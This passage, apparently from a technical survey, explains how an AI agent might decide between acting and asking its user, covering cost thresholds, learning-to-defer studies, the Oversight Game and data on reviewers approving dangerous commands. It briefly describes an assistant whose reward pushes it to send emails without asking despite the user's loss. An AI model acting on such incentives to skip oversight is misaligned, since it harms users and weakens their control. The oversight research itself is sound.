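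The starting estimate makes the email test harder to pass. Without borrowed data, the agent would need 149 approvals under the earlier formula for a record without errors. With it, the agent needs more approvals from Ana, because the group refused two requests in ten, which is evidence against an approval rate of 98%.

As with the limits on error rates, a developer who cares only about average results could use the mean instead. But the mean is 0.80, which is already above 0.75, so the assistant would place Ana's orders before she had answered any questions, based only on other people's approvals. Using the 5th percentile protects her in case she differs from them.

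These counts treat every order of one type as equally relevant. A developer could instead weight each past response by its similarity to the new case. If ten approved toner orders each count for a tenth when the assistant proposes a freezer, together they add 1, and the estimate moves from Beta(8, 2) to Beta(9, 2), with a mean of 0.82. The developer could also give older responses less weight. Maes and Kozierok used a cruder method, deleting the oldest example whenever the memory was full, partly so that the agent could follow changes in the user's habits.

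### What an approval does not establish

The estimate so far is the probability that Ana would approve an order, but the cost formula requires the probability that the order is right. When the choice is a matter of taste, such as between two equally good suppliers, the order is right if she approves it. But she may also approve an order that is wrong, for example if the assistant has misread the stock list and is ordering toner for a printer the office no longer owns.

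The two probabilities can be far apart. Suppose Ana approves every right order and also half of the wrong ones, perhaps because she sometimes approves without reading. If p is the share of orders that are right, her approval rate is:

**approval rate = p + ½ × (1 − p)**

An approval rate of 0.90 then means that only 80% of the orders are right. At the 5th percentile of 0.77, only 54% are right, well below the 75% that her costs require. For p to reach 0.75, the approval rate has to be at least 0.875. Establishing that from the same starting estimate would take 28 approvals in a row, compared with nine if she caught every error.

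People sometimes approve requests they have no good reason to approve. In part of their experiment, Wu and colleagues included requests for data that the task did not need. Participants who thought the data were necessary shared them about 78% of the time, and those who correctly judged the data unnecessary still shared them about 38% of the time. Some may not have minded sharing, but none of these approvals meant that the agent needed the data.

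A developer should therefore keep a second count for correctness, based on returned goods, client complaints and a sample of cases that somebody checks carefully. The assistant can then ask when either Ana's approval or the order's correctness is too uncertain. In most offices the second count will cover far fewer cases than the first, because checking an outcome takes more work than clicking to approve an order.

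### How well past permissions predict new ones

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model could predict people's permissions from their history. The 205 participants each answered 20 questions about sharing data in areas such as travel, finance and health, choosing from "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "no, never share".

The prediction system first used collaborative filtering to suggest answers based on similar people's decisions. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then used those suggestions and the person's past decisions, age range, education and attitudes to privacy to predict "allow" or "deny" with a confidence score. In-context learning puts past decisions in the prompt, so a new decision can affect the next prediction without retraining.

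The system passed on a suggestion from similar people only if it was very reliable, as it was for 35% of requests. When Wu and colleagues included the less reliable suggestions, the combined predictions got worse.

| Past queries available | Accuracy | Share of refusals predicted as "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The first one to four queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, more than all later queries combined. However, one query could involve several kinds of data, so there were more responses than queries.

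Without any history, the system was right 66.9% of the time, making it less accurate than a rule that always predicted "allow". That rule would have been right 69.3% of the time, because people had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test. The system was still more useful because it caught about 70% of the refusals, while the rule would have caught none.

With full history, the person had refused about one in fourteen of the actions that the system predicted they would allow. That error rate would be acceptable for Ana's orders but not for her emails.

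Raising the confidence threshold to 0.91 increased accuracy to 94.4%, but only 25.9% of requests scored that high, so a person would still have to decide the other 74.1%. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better on its high-confidence predictions, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests, but it was less accurate across all requests (83.3%). The language model's stated confidence seems to have been a weaker guide than agreement among similar people.

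Wu and colleagues trained and tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers. All of these figures therefore leave out the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which matter most for escalation. When the data were necessary for the task, people wanted this more than half the time. The experiment shows how well a model can predict a settled preference, but not how well it can recognise that a person wants to be asked.

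Accuracy also varied widely between people, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst. The best-predicted users had somewhat longer histories, about 12 queries compared with 9, and tended to be more consistent across areas of life. One person readily shared data about travel, health and the home but refused to share it for finance, shopping and social life. The system's accuracy for that person was 49%, probably because it applied the pattern from one group of topics to the other. Ana, who is relaxed about orders and strict about email, could have the same problem unless the developer keeps the two separate.

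Accuracy also varied by the kind of data, from 100% for fitness goals to 59% for payment details. For payment details the system was far too cautious, predicting a refusal in 87.5% of the cases where the person had said yes. Wrongly predicting a refusal is better than wrongly predicting approval, because it leads to unnecessary questions rather than unwanted sharing.

### Predicting when a person will step in

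*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people using an agent in their own web browsers. Each person completed 20 tasks, ten set by the researchers and ten of their own choosing, such as finding a flight or drafting a post. The agent ran on GPT-4o and showed each action before taking it. The user could pause it or take over at any time. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, has 400 recorded tasks and more than 4,200 actions.

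People stepped in for different reasons. Some corrected a mistake or helped an agent that was stuck repeating itself. Others had a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, and realized this only when the agent was about to choose the wrong one. People also took over parts of a page that the agent couldn't operate, such as a CAPTCHA. Taking over for this last reason shows no disapproval of the agent's plan, so it shouldn't count as a refusal.

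Guo and colleagues measured how often each person stepped in, how much they did, how late in the task they did it, and whether they handed control back. A clustering program then sorted the 20 people into four groups:

- Hands-off users rarely stepped in at all.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and did a lot themselves, sometimes returning control to the agent.
- Collaborative users made short, early corrections and nearly always handed control back.
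- Takeover users stepped in seldom and late, and then usually finished the task themselves.

The researchers chose the number of groups in advance. They studied only 20 people, all aged between 20 and 30 and familiar with AI agents, which is too few to show that people naturally fall into these groups.

Guo and colleagues next trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. They left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict. Users had intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. The table shows some of the results, including those for two simple rules used for comparison.

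| Predictor | Accuracy over all steps | Interventions it predicted | Predicted interventions that were real | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict an intervention | 85.3% | 0% | none made | 0 |
| Always predict an intervention | 14.7% | 100% | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 32.4% | 17.9% | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B before fine-tuning | 23.9% | 91.9% | 15.4% | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B after fine-tuning | 85.3% | 21.6% | 50.0% | 0.303 |

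Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Gemma, an open model from Google, by 61.4 percentage points, and that of a smaller model, LLaVA 8B, by 63.4 points, from 18.3% to 81.7%. Gemma's gain was large because the untuned model had predicted an intervention at almost every step. The tuned Gemma was only as accurate as a rule that never predicts an intervention. Both made 37 errors: the rule missed all 37 interventions, while the tuned Gemma missed 29 and predicted 8 that did not happen.

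The other columns show that the model had learned something. It predicted 8 of the 37 interventions, and half of its intervention predictions were right, over three times the rate it would have achieved by predicting an intervention every time. The timing score runs from 0 to 1. It rewards a prediction at the right step and penalizes earlier false alarms more the further they are from that step. The tuned Gemma narrowly had the highest score, but at 0.303 it was still low.

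Whether such a model is worth using depends on how much worse a missed intervention is than a question. Suppose that each question adds a penalty of 1, that each missed intervention adds E, and that asking prevents the harm. Over the 251 steps, the total penalty is 37E for never asking and 251 for always asking. An agent that follows the tuned Gemma's predictions asks 16 times and misses 29 interventions, for a total of 29E + 16. This is the lowest of the three totals only if E is between 2 and about 8. With Ana's figure of 4 for orders, the agent's total is 132, compared with 148 for never asking. With her figure of 50 for email, it is 1,466, compared with 251 for always asking.

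Guo and colleagues also trained LLaVA further on each style separately. Each model was generally the best at predicting its own group, but the hands-on model predicted the takeover group better than the takeover model did. The takeover data contained only 11 interventions in 131 steps, compared with 37 in 296 for the hands-on group. When a group's record is that short, a larger record from people who behave differently can be more useful. In Ben's first weeks, a model trained on Ana's record may predict his replies better than one trained on the few he has given.

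In a follow-up, the researchers built the predictions into the agent, so that it asked only when an intervention seemed likely. Four of the original 20 participants and 12 new ones tried it. Their ratings on six questions about control, effort and usefulness were on average 36.8% higher than the original group's ratings of the earlier agent.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. The 12 newcomers had never used the earlier agent, and the four who returned may have been the most enthusiastic. Nobody tested a version that asked equally often but at random moments, so some of the improvement could come from asking less rather than asking at the right time. The questionnaire measured opinions, and an agent that asks less can be more pleasant to use even if it makes more mistakes.

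### How supervision changes with experience

How a person supervises an agent may change over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

People who approve everything automatically also interrupted more. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), and experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

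A beginner's record will therefore consist mostly of approvals, and an experienced user's mostly of interruptions. If Ana switches to automatic approval, a developer who counts only her explicit replies will see a few interruptions and no approvals, so her approval rate will appear to fall just when she has come to trust the assistant more. Counting every uninterrupted action as an approval would be the opposite mistake, since she may not have seen them all.

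Many interruptions are not refusals. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from people who found Claude slow or excessive, and 7% from people who already had enough help to continue alone. These percentages are approximate because Claude sorted the interruptions into categories itself.

The comparison is also limited evidence that people change. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start. They may also give the agent longer tasks, with more chances to interrupt in each turn. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Nearly all of this is software work, where people can often undo a mistake.

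When a person changes a setting, a developer can also use the change to check what they said at the start about how bad mistakes would be compared with interruptions. Suppose Ana turns off questions about toner when the assistant's orders are right 90% of the time. By the earlier formula, a wrong order can be no worse for her than ten interruptions. If she keeps the questions on for emails that are right 97% of the time, a bad email must be at least as bad as 33 interruptions. Both results fit the figures she gave, 4 for a wrong order and 50 for a bad email. The reasoning works only if she has a fair idea of how reliable the assistant is and has actually chosen the setting. Someone who has never opened the settings page may dislike the questions as much as anyone. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and Anthropic notes that part of the rise in automatic approval may come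 from people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

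## Training the choice between acting and asking

In the methods described so far, the developer estimates how likely the assistant is to be right and compares that estimate with a threshold. A developer can also train a model to choose between acting and asking, using a record of how cases turn out when the assistant decides and when a person does. The model then picks the assistant or the person, whichever is likely to do better.

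### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejected case, whatever happens next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that somebody still has to decide the case and may get it wrong. In their example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so it would normally pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model's uncertain answer is better. Madras and colleagues called their approach learning to defer.

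Let q be the probability that the reviewer's decision is right. Asking then costs one interruption plus the expected harm from the reviewer's own mistakes:

**expected cost of asking = (1 − q) × E + I**

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also defines the penalty for deferring as the expert's error times a weight, plus a constant.

Suppose the assistant has a 90% chance of being right about one of Ben's orders and the same chance of being right about one of Ana's emails. Ben is right about orders 85% of the time, and Ana is right about emails 97% of the time.

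| Decision | Cost of an error | Reviewer's accuracy | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's order | 20 | 85% | 0.10 × 20 = 2 | 0.15 × 20 + 1 = 4 |
| Ana's email | 50 | 97% | 0.10 × 50 = 5 | 0.03 × 50 + 1 = 2.5 |

The assistant should place Ben's order and ask Ana about the email. If Ben never made mistakes, asking him would carry a penalty of only 1, and the assistant should ask him too. Ben may still want to make the final decision on his own orders, in which case he needs a standing rule, because the calculation counts only errors and interruptions.

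The formula treats Ben as if he decided from scratch, but he usually sees a proposal and approves or refuses it. Suppose he approves every right order and catches a share k of the wrong ones. Asking then removes only that share of the expected harm, and the rule becomes:

**ask if p < 1 − I/(k × E)**

If Ben and Ana each catch half of the wrong orders, his threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and hers falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Hers falls further because a wrong order bothers her less than it bothers Ben, so a question that prevents only half the harm is rarely worth asking.

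The reviewer cannot be wrong about a matter of taste, so q is 1 and the original formula applies. Madras and colleagues proved more generally that if the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer is equivalent to applying a fixed penalty for asking. Training the choice can therefore help only when the reviewer is better at some cases than at others.

### The joint loss and its substitute

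Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the system into two functions. A classifier h gives an answer to each case x, and a rejector r decides who has the final say, with r = 1 for the person and r = 0 for the classifier. If y is the right answer and m is the person's answer, the system's loss is:

**joint loss = average of { [h(x) ≠ y] × (1 − r(x)) + [m ≠ y] × r(x) }**

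Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, so the loss is the share of cases that the classifier and the person together get wrong. It is lowest when the system asks in exactly the cases where the person is more likely to be right than the classifier.

This loss is hard to minimise directly. Developers train a neural network through many small adjustments, each meant to lower the loss a little. Here a small adjustment usually leaves the loss unchanged, because the brackets stay at 0 or 1 until an answer changes. The two functions also depend on each other. Better answers about billing disputes lower the loss only if the rejector sends disputes to the classifier, and it should do that only if the classifier already answers them well. Training can therefore settle on a poor combination of the two.

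Mozannar and Sontag replaced the joint loss with a surrogate, a smooth function that is easier to minimise. They treat "ask" as one more possible answer. The network divides a total of 1 between all the answers, including "ask", and the surrogate for each training case is:

**surrogate loss = −log(share of y) − [m = y] × log(share of "ask")**

The second term disappears if the person got the training case wrong, so training raises only the share of the right answer. If the person got it right, training also pushes up the share of "ask", and a larger share for either one leaves less for the other.

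With ideal training, the classifier's best answer gets a share of p/(1 + q) and "ask" gets q/(1 + q). These shares are 0.49 and 0.46 for Ben's order, so the system acts, and 0.46 and 0.49 for Ana's email, so it asks. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising the surrogate leads to the same choices as minimising the joint loss, provided the network is flexible enough and has enough data.

Mozannar and Sontag compared this method with a simpler one that estimates the classifier's and the person's accuracy separately and picks whichever is higher. One test used small photographs and a simulated person who made mistakes at the same rates as real annotators and was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system was right 96.3% of the time, and the simpler method 95.1%. But the joint system asked for help on 48% of the photographs, compared with 21% for the simpler method. It asked about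 23 extra questions for each mistake it avoided, which would be worthwhile for Ana's emails, but not for her orders and not quite for Ben's. The loss in this test included no penalty for asking, though they note that a developer can add one.

Joint training had a larger advantage when data were scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert who recognised only half of the ten categories, the joint system reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler method. Joint training helps partly because it lets the classifier concentrate on cases the person handles badly. An office assistant would probably gain less, since it usually runs on a finished language model that nobody retrains for each manager, so the developer can train only the rejector.

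A system that combines an agent and a reviewer can also treat groups more unequally than either does alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested the simpler method on detecting hate speech, with a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate for tweets in African-American English and for other tweets. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets, and the reviewer alone had a gap of 3 points. When the two were combined, the gap was 44.9 points. Joint training did not significantly reduce it, so developers should test the whole system for errors as well as the agent and the reviewer separately.

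### Reviewers the system has not seen

A rejector trained on Ana's answers does not reflect what Ben is good at, and retraining it for every new colleague would be slow. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) describes one system trained on many reviewers and given a small set of the current reviewer's past answers, along with the correct answers. The system gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. If Ben is a poor judge of orders in general but good with printer supplies, the system can still ask him about toner.

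In a simulation, Tailor and colleagues used three reviewers who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and included a group of hard cases on which the model could only guess. A system built around the average reviewer asked about the same cases regardless of who was reviewing. The adaptive system never asked the worst reviewer and sent all of the hard cases to the best one.

They also tested the method on images, using 50 past answers per reviewer for everyday objects and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. The reviewers were again simulated, each with perfect knowledge of a few categories. Adapting to the reviewer helped less as the reviewers' specialities became more alike. If Ana and Ben are about equally good at checking orders, one policy for both would work almost as well as separate ones.

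When the system had no past answers from a reviewer, it acted alone in nearly 99% of cases. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, but it would usually be the wrong default for an office assistant. In Ben's first week, the assistant has neither past answers from him nor a record of its own on his billing disputes. Their other suggestion, to treat a new reviewer as average until there is some evidence, fits this situation better.

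Later work tries to make adaptation to new reviewers more reliable. According to *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, existing methods can perform poorly when a new reviewer is unlike anyone in the training data, because the network learns shortcuts tied to particular categories. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) reports a relative improvement of up to 28% over earlier methods for reviewers of medical images who were not in the training data.

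Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of labels each reviewer must supply. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses one shared model and a few examples from each reviewer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a deferral policy. Its method finds the plausible answers for each case and, if there are several, sends the case to the most suitable reviewer. The method needed up to 91.3% fewer reviewer labels than learned policies and did as well or better when data were scarce.

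A reviewer's accuracy can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) makes the choice depend on whether the reviewer's recent answers were right, so the system can ask less when, for example, a reviewer tires. The system can check the reviewer's accuracy only on cases it passes on, and otherwise it reuses the last result it saw. After Ben makes a mistake, the assistant might therefore ask him less and be slow to detect that he has improved. Occasionally asking him a question at random would help it notice.

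*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from a stream of decisions while the available reviewers change. Its general guarantee is that the total extra loss grows no faster than the number of decisions to the power of two-thirds. The limit on the average extra loss therefore shrinks slowly, and making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many decisions. That may suit a large review team, but an assistant with two managers would take far too long to gather that many decisions.

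### Updating the estimate during a task

Learning-to-defer methods usually make one choice per case, but an agent's chance of success can change while it works. In Shaikh's Bayesian self-escalation, a small model estimates at each step how likely it is to finish the task successfully. If the estimate falls below that step's threshold, the small model hands the task to a stronger model.

Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of success and is easiest to apply using odds. Suppose 60% of tasks succeed, so the odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The model then assigns similar probabilities to several possible next words, which happens twice as often in runs that fail as in runs that succeed. The odds halve to 0.75, and the probability of success falls to 43%. A second, independent sign of the same strength lowers it to 27%. The developer has to learn from finished runs how much each sign should count.

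The developer calculates the thresholds backwards from the end of the task. Take one of Ana's glove orders, and assume her answer would always be right. At the last step, the assistant should ask if the probability is below 0.75, as before. One step earlier, it could still look up last month's invoice, at a cost of 0.05 interruptions. Suppose the invoice matches 90% of right orders and 20% of wrong ones, and the order is 70% likely to be right:

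- The invoice matches 69% of the time. The probability rises to 0.91, and the assistant places the order, with an expected harm of 0.35.
- It fails to match 31% of the time. The probability falls to 0.23, and the assistant asks, at a cost of 1.

Checking first gives an average loss of 0.05 + 0.69 × 0.35 + 0.31 × 1, or about 0.60, while asking immediately gives a loss of 1. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities gives a threshold of about 0.43 before the check and 0.75 after it. For a longer task, the developer does the same calculation for each step, working backward from the last to the first.

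Shaikh's 40-step simulation supports updating the estimate more than changing the threshold. A single threshold, tuned in advance and applied to the same updated estimate, got 95.8% of answers right, against 96.0% for the full schedule, at the same cost of 0.111 per task for computing and handovers. A rule that reacted to any one bad sign, without adding up the evidence, got 91.0% right at a cost of 0.114 and 95.6% at a cost of 0.118. So even in a simulation built to satisfy the theory, a fixed threshold was nearly as good as the best possible policy, provided its score used all the evidence so far.

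The schedule also depends heavily on the cost of each step. When Shaikh multiplied this cost by ten, the best threshold for the first half of the task rose to nearly 1, which means handing over almost everything immediately. Misleading signs were more harmful. When 30% of the failing tasks looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over 37% of the time instead of 47%.

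The test on real models used 257 short programming tasks. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, solved 62.3% of them alone, and the 7B version solved 80.9%. The small model's estimate came from its token probabilities, and it handed the task to the larger model when the estimate fell below a constant threshold. It handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together, the two models generated slightly less text than the small model would have alone. Letting the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over took 1.41 times as much text to reach 75.0%.

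These figures overstate the computation saved, because text from the larger model takes more computation to generate. Stopping early also means relying on a weaker estimate. Its AUROC was 0.51 at the start, barely better than chance, and reached 0.76 only at the end. The test used a constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether thresholds calculated backwards would help a real agent.

The helper's overall accuracy can be misleading. The larger model solved 81% of all tasks, including about 96% of those the small model had solved, but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the small model had failed. A developer who used 81% as q in the formula would overestimate the value of asking on the tasks where the agent needs help.

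Several things change when the helper is a person:

- Ana may not answer for an hour, and the price of interrupting her depends on what she is doing. A stronger model costs roughly the same each time.
- A stronger model can read the whole record of the work so far. Ana needs a short summary, and the time she spends reading it is part of the interruption cost.
- In Shaikh's method, the helper finishes the task. Ana would more likely answer one question and let the assistant continue, so the calculation has to allow for her answer and for later questions.
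- An abandoned half-written program does no harm, but an office assistant may already have emailed a supplier by the time it stops.

The method estimates the chance of success separately from how bad a wrong order or an interruption would be, which suits personal thresholds. If Ana decides that a wrong order is as bad as eight interruptions instead of four, the developer can recalculate the thresholds without collecting new data or retraining.

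### The Oversight Game

The methods above treat the person as a fixed source of answers, but people also decide how closely to supervise. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this decision and the agent's decision to ask as a mathematical game. At each step, an already trained agent proposes an action. A control layer around the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and the person simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

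| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The person can correct the action or shut the agent down |

The person cannot stop an agent that plays, so safety depends on the agent having a reason to ask. Overman and Bayati's main theorem is about an agent that switches from asking to playing in one situation while everything else stays the same. V_A is the agent's expected total reward, and V_H is the person's. The theorem has two conditions.

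The first is that the game has a potential, a single function Φ that tracks both sides' incentives. Whenever either side changes its own behaviour and the other doesn't, the change in that side's expected reward must equal the change in Φ. It follows that the person's reward has two parts:

**V_H = Φ + U_H**

Here U_H depends only on the agent's behaviour. The second condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that this part does not fall when the agent stops asking:

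**U_H(play) ≥ U_H(ask)**

Under these conditions, the agent cannot gain from more autonomy at the person's expense:

**if V_A(play) ≥ V_A(ask), then V_H(play) ≥ V_H(ask)**

In the proof, Φ does not fall if playing makes the agent no worse off. By the second condition, U_H does not fall either, so neither does their sum.

The theorem can also show when an agent has the wrong incentives. Suppose a developer rewards the assistant for the number of emails it sends per hour. The assistant then gains by sending Ana's email without asking, even though she loses 5 on average, compared with 2.5 if it asks. Because the assistant gains while Ana loses, at least one of the theorem's conditions must be false.

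The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. That reward falls when an unsafe action goes ahead, when the agent asks, and when the person oversees. The theorem is then almost trivial, because any change that raises one's reward raises the other's equally. The hard part is writing a reward that matches what Ana cares about in every situation the assistant may meet.

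This makes the first condition the hardest to meet in practice. Overman and Bayati show that small mismatches are tolerable in principle. If each side's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the person's loss from the switch is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, a mismatch of only 0.05 interruptions per step still allows a worst-case loss of 20 interruptions, so the bound gives Ana little reassurance.

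The ask-burden assumption is easier to accept, since questions are usually a nuisance. It can still fail if Ana values being asked for its own sake. The loss of trust that Oh and colleagues found suggests that some people do. A developer can account for this by including the lost trust in the shared reward.

For their main experiment, Overman and Bayati turned 144 descriptions of office and household tasks into simulated decisions. In one task, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but does not say when access should end. Claude Opus 4.5 divided each task into steps and set the probabilities of harm. Two copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, trained separately, played the roles of agent and person.

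On 30 tasks the models had not seen in training, the trained agent asked at about 99% of the risky steps and 4% of the safe ones. The model playing the person oversaw almost the same steps. The average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. These results are good evidence that two models that share a reward can learn to coordinate, even though each trains separately.

It is much weaker evidence about Ana and an assistant. No people took part, and the simulation prevented the harm whenever the agent asked and the simulated reviewer oversaw, so the reviewer never made a mistake. The prompts also told both models to be careful with ambiguous or risky actions, and before training they intervened at about 85% of the risky steps. Much of what they learned was to leave the safe steps alone. The experiment did not include a fixed confidence threshold, which might have done nearly as well.

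### What each method needs to learn from

The methods differ most in the data they need and in what they can adapt to.

| Method | Data | Adapts to one person? | Adapts to one type of decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer to one reviewer | Thousands of cases with the right answer, many with that person's answer | Yes | Yes, if it has enough examples |
| Learning to defer to unseen reviewers | Answers from many people, plus 50 to 140 from the new one | Yes | Partly, through similar past cases |
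| Bayesian self-escalation | Finished tasks with known outcomes | Only through that person's costs | Yes, with a separate starting probability and costs |
| Oversight Game | Thousands of simulated tasks with assumed harms | Only if the simulated person resembles the real one | Yes, through the description of the situation |

The cost-sensitive fine-tuning that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested does not adapt on its own to the costs or the agent's accuracy, since the prompt has to supply both.

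Ana and Ben's office can't provide this much data. Learning to defer is especially demanding because someone other than the reviewer has to establish the right answer, and the Oversight Game trained on up to 3,200 simulated tasks per run. But a small office can use the cost comparison without training anything. If someone checks 40 of Ben's decisions about orders and finds 34 right, his accuracy is probably between 71% and 93%. His threshold, q − I/E, is then between 0.66 and 0.88. The order that scored 0.90 is above this whole range, so the assistant can act on it without asking, provided the score is calibrated and Ben is as accurate on the orders the assistant would ask about as on the 40 that were checked.

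## Allowing for the reviewer's limited attention

Nearly every method so far assumes that Ana answers her fiftieth question of the day as carefully as her first. If she reads less carefully as the number of questions grows, each question makes the later ones less useful. A threshold that would be right for each decision on its own can then give worse results over the whole day than a threshold that accounts for this effect.

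Suppose the assistant drafts ten routine replies in the morning, each with a 97% chance of being right, and ten difficult ones in the afternoon, each with an 80% chance. A bad email is as bad for Ana as 50 interruptions, so the expected harm of sending a reply without her review is equivalent to 1.5 interruptions for a routine reply and 10 for a difficult one. She catches 90% of the bad emails among the first ten she reviews in a day, but only half after that.

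| Policy | Expected cost, morning | Expected cost, afternoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 20 emails | 10 × (1 + 0.1 × 1.5) = 11.5 | 10 × (1 + 0.5 × 10) = 60 | 71.5 |
| Ask only about the difficult ones | 10 × 1.5 = 15 | 10 × (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 20 | 35 |

Judged individually, all 20 questions are worth asking. A morning question lowers Ana's expected loss from 1.5 to 1.15, and an afternoon question lowers it from 10 to 6 even when she is tired. But the ten morning questions lower her morning losses by only 3.5 in total and raise her afternoon losses by 40.

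The developer can correct for this by including the damage to later questions in the interruption cost, I. Each morning question makes one afternoon question worse by 4, so I rises from 1 to 5. The earlier rule for a reviewer who catches a share k of mistakes, 1 − I/(k × E), then gives a morning threshold of 0.89 instead of 0.98, and the assistant sends the routine replies without asking. This requires the developer to forecast how many difficult emails will arrive in the afternoon and to know how quickly Ana's attention fades.

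### How many dangerous requests people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on reviewers' attention with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

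Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a separate model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

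If Ana caught only 17% of bad emails, her email threshold would fall from 0.98 to 0.88, and if she caught 5%, it would fall to 0.60. A mistaken order is as bad as four interruptions, so if she caught 17% of bad orders, a question would prevent at most 0.17 × 4 = 0.68 interruptions' worth of harm. That is less than the one interruption the question causes, so the assistant should never ask about orders.

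Fatigue explains the smaller part of the failure, since people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. On these figures, people would still approve most of the dangerous commands if they saw five prompts instead of 50.

The rates for people at work could be quite different. The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command put nothing of theirs at risk. They did not know which behaviour the study was measuring, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. The comparison with auto mode also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

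Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. In an independent comment on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

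Data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less decisive than the experiment because a model graded the harm and because people chose their own mode, which means part of the gap may come from differences in who uses each mode and for what.

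### Asking about plans instead of single actions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex and look at plans more closely.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless. OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer in Codex, which cannot get tired, approved 99.1% of the actions that reached it in a sample of internal traffic. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, and someone may reject a sound one because they prefer another approach. The experiment is better evidence that people click through prompts, because every tester should have refused.

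Still, the contrast is a reason to ask about fewer and larger decisions. Rather than interrupt Ana ten times a week about single orders, the assistant could show her a list on Monday of what it plans to buy, from whom and for how much. She would see that toner is on the list twice, which she could easily miss if the two orders came up three days apart. The assistant would still need a rule for asking her again if a price rose or a supplier ran out, since a plan covers only what the agent foresaw. It is also unclear how much safer this would be, because the 39% measures how often people reject plans, not how many of the bad plans they catch.

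Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. If a threshold of 0.98 for email annoys Ana into turning off the questions, she has less protection than a threshold of 0.90 would have given her.

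### A simulated reviewer who tires

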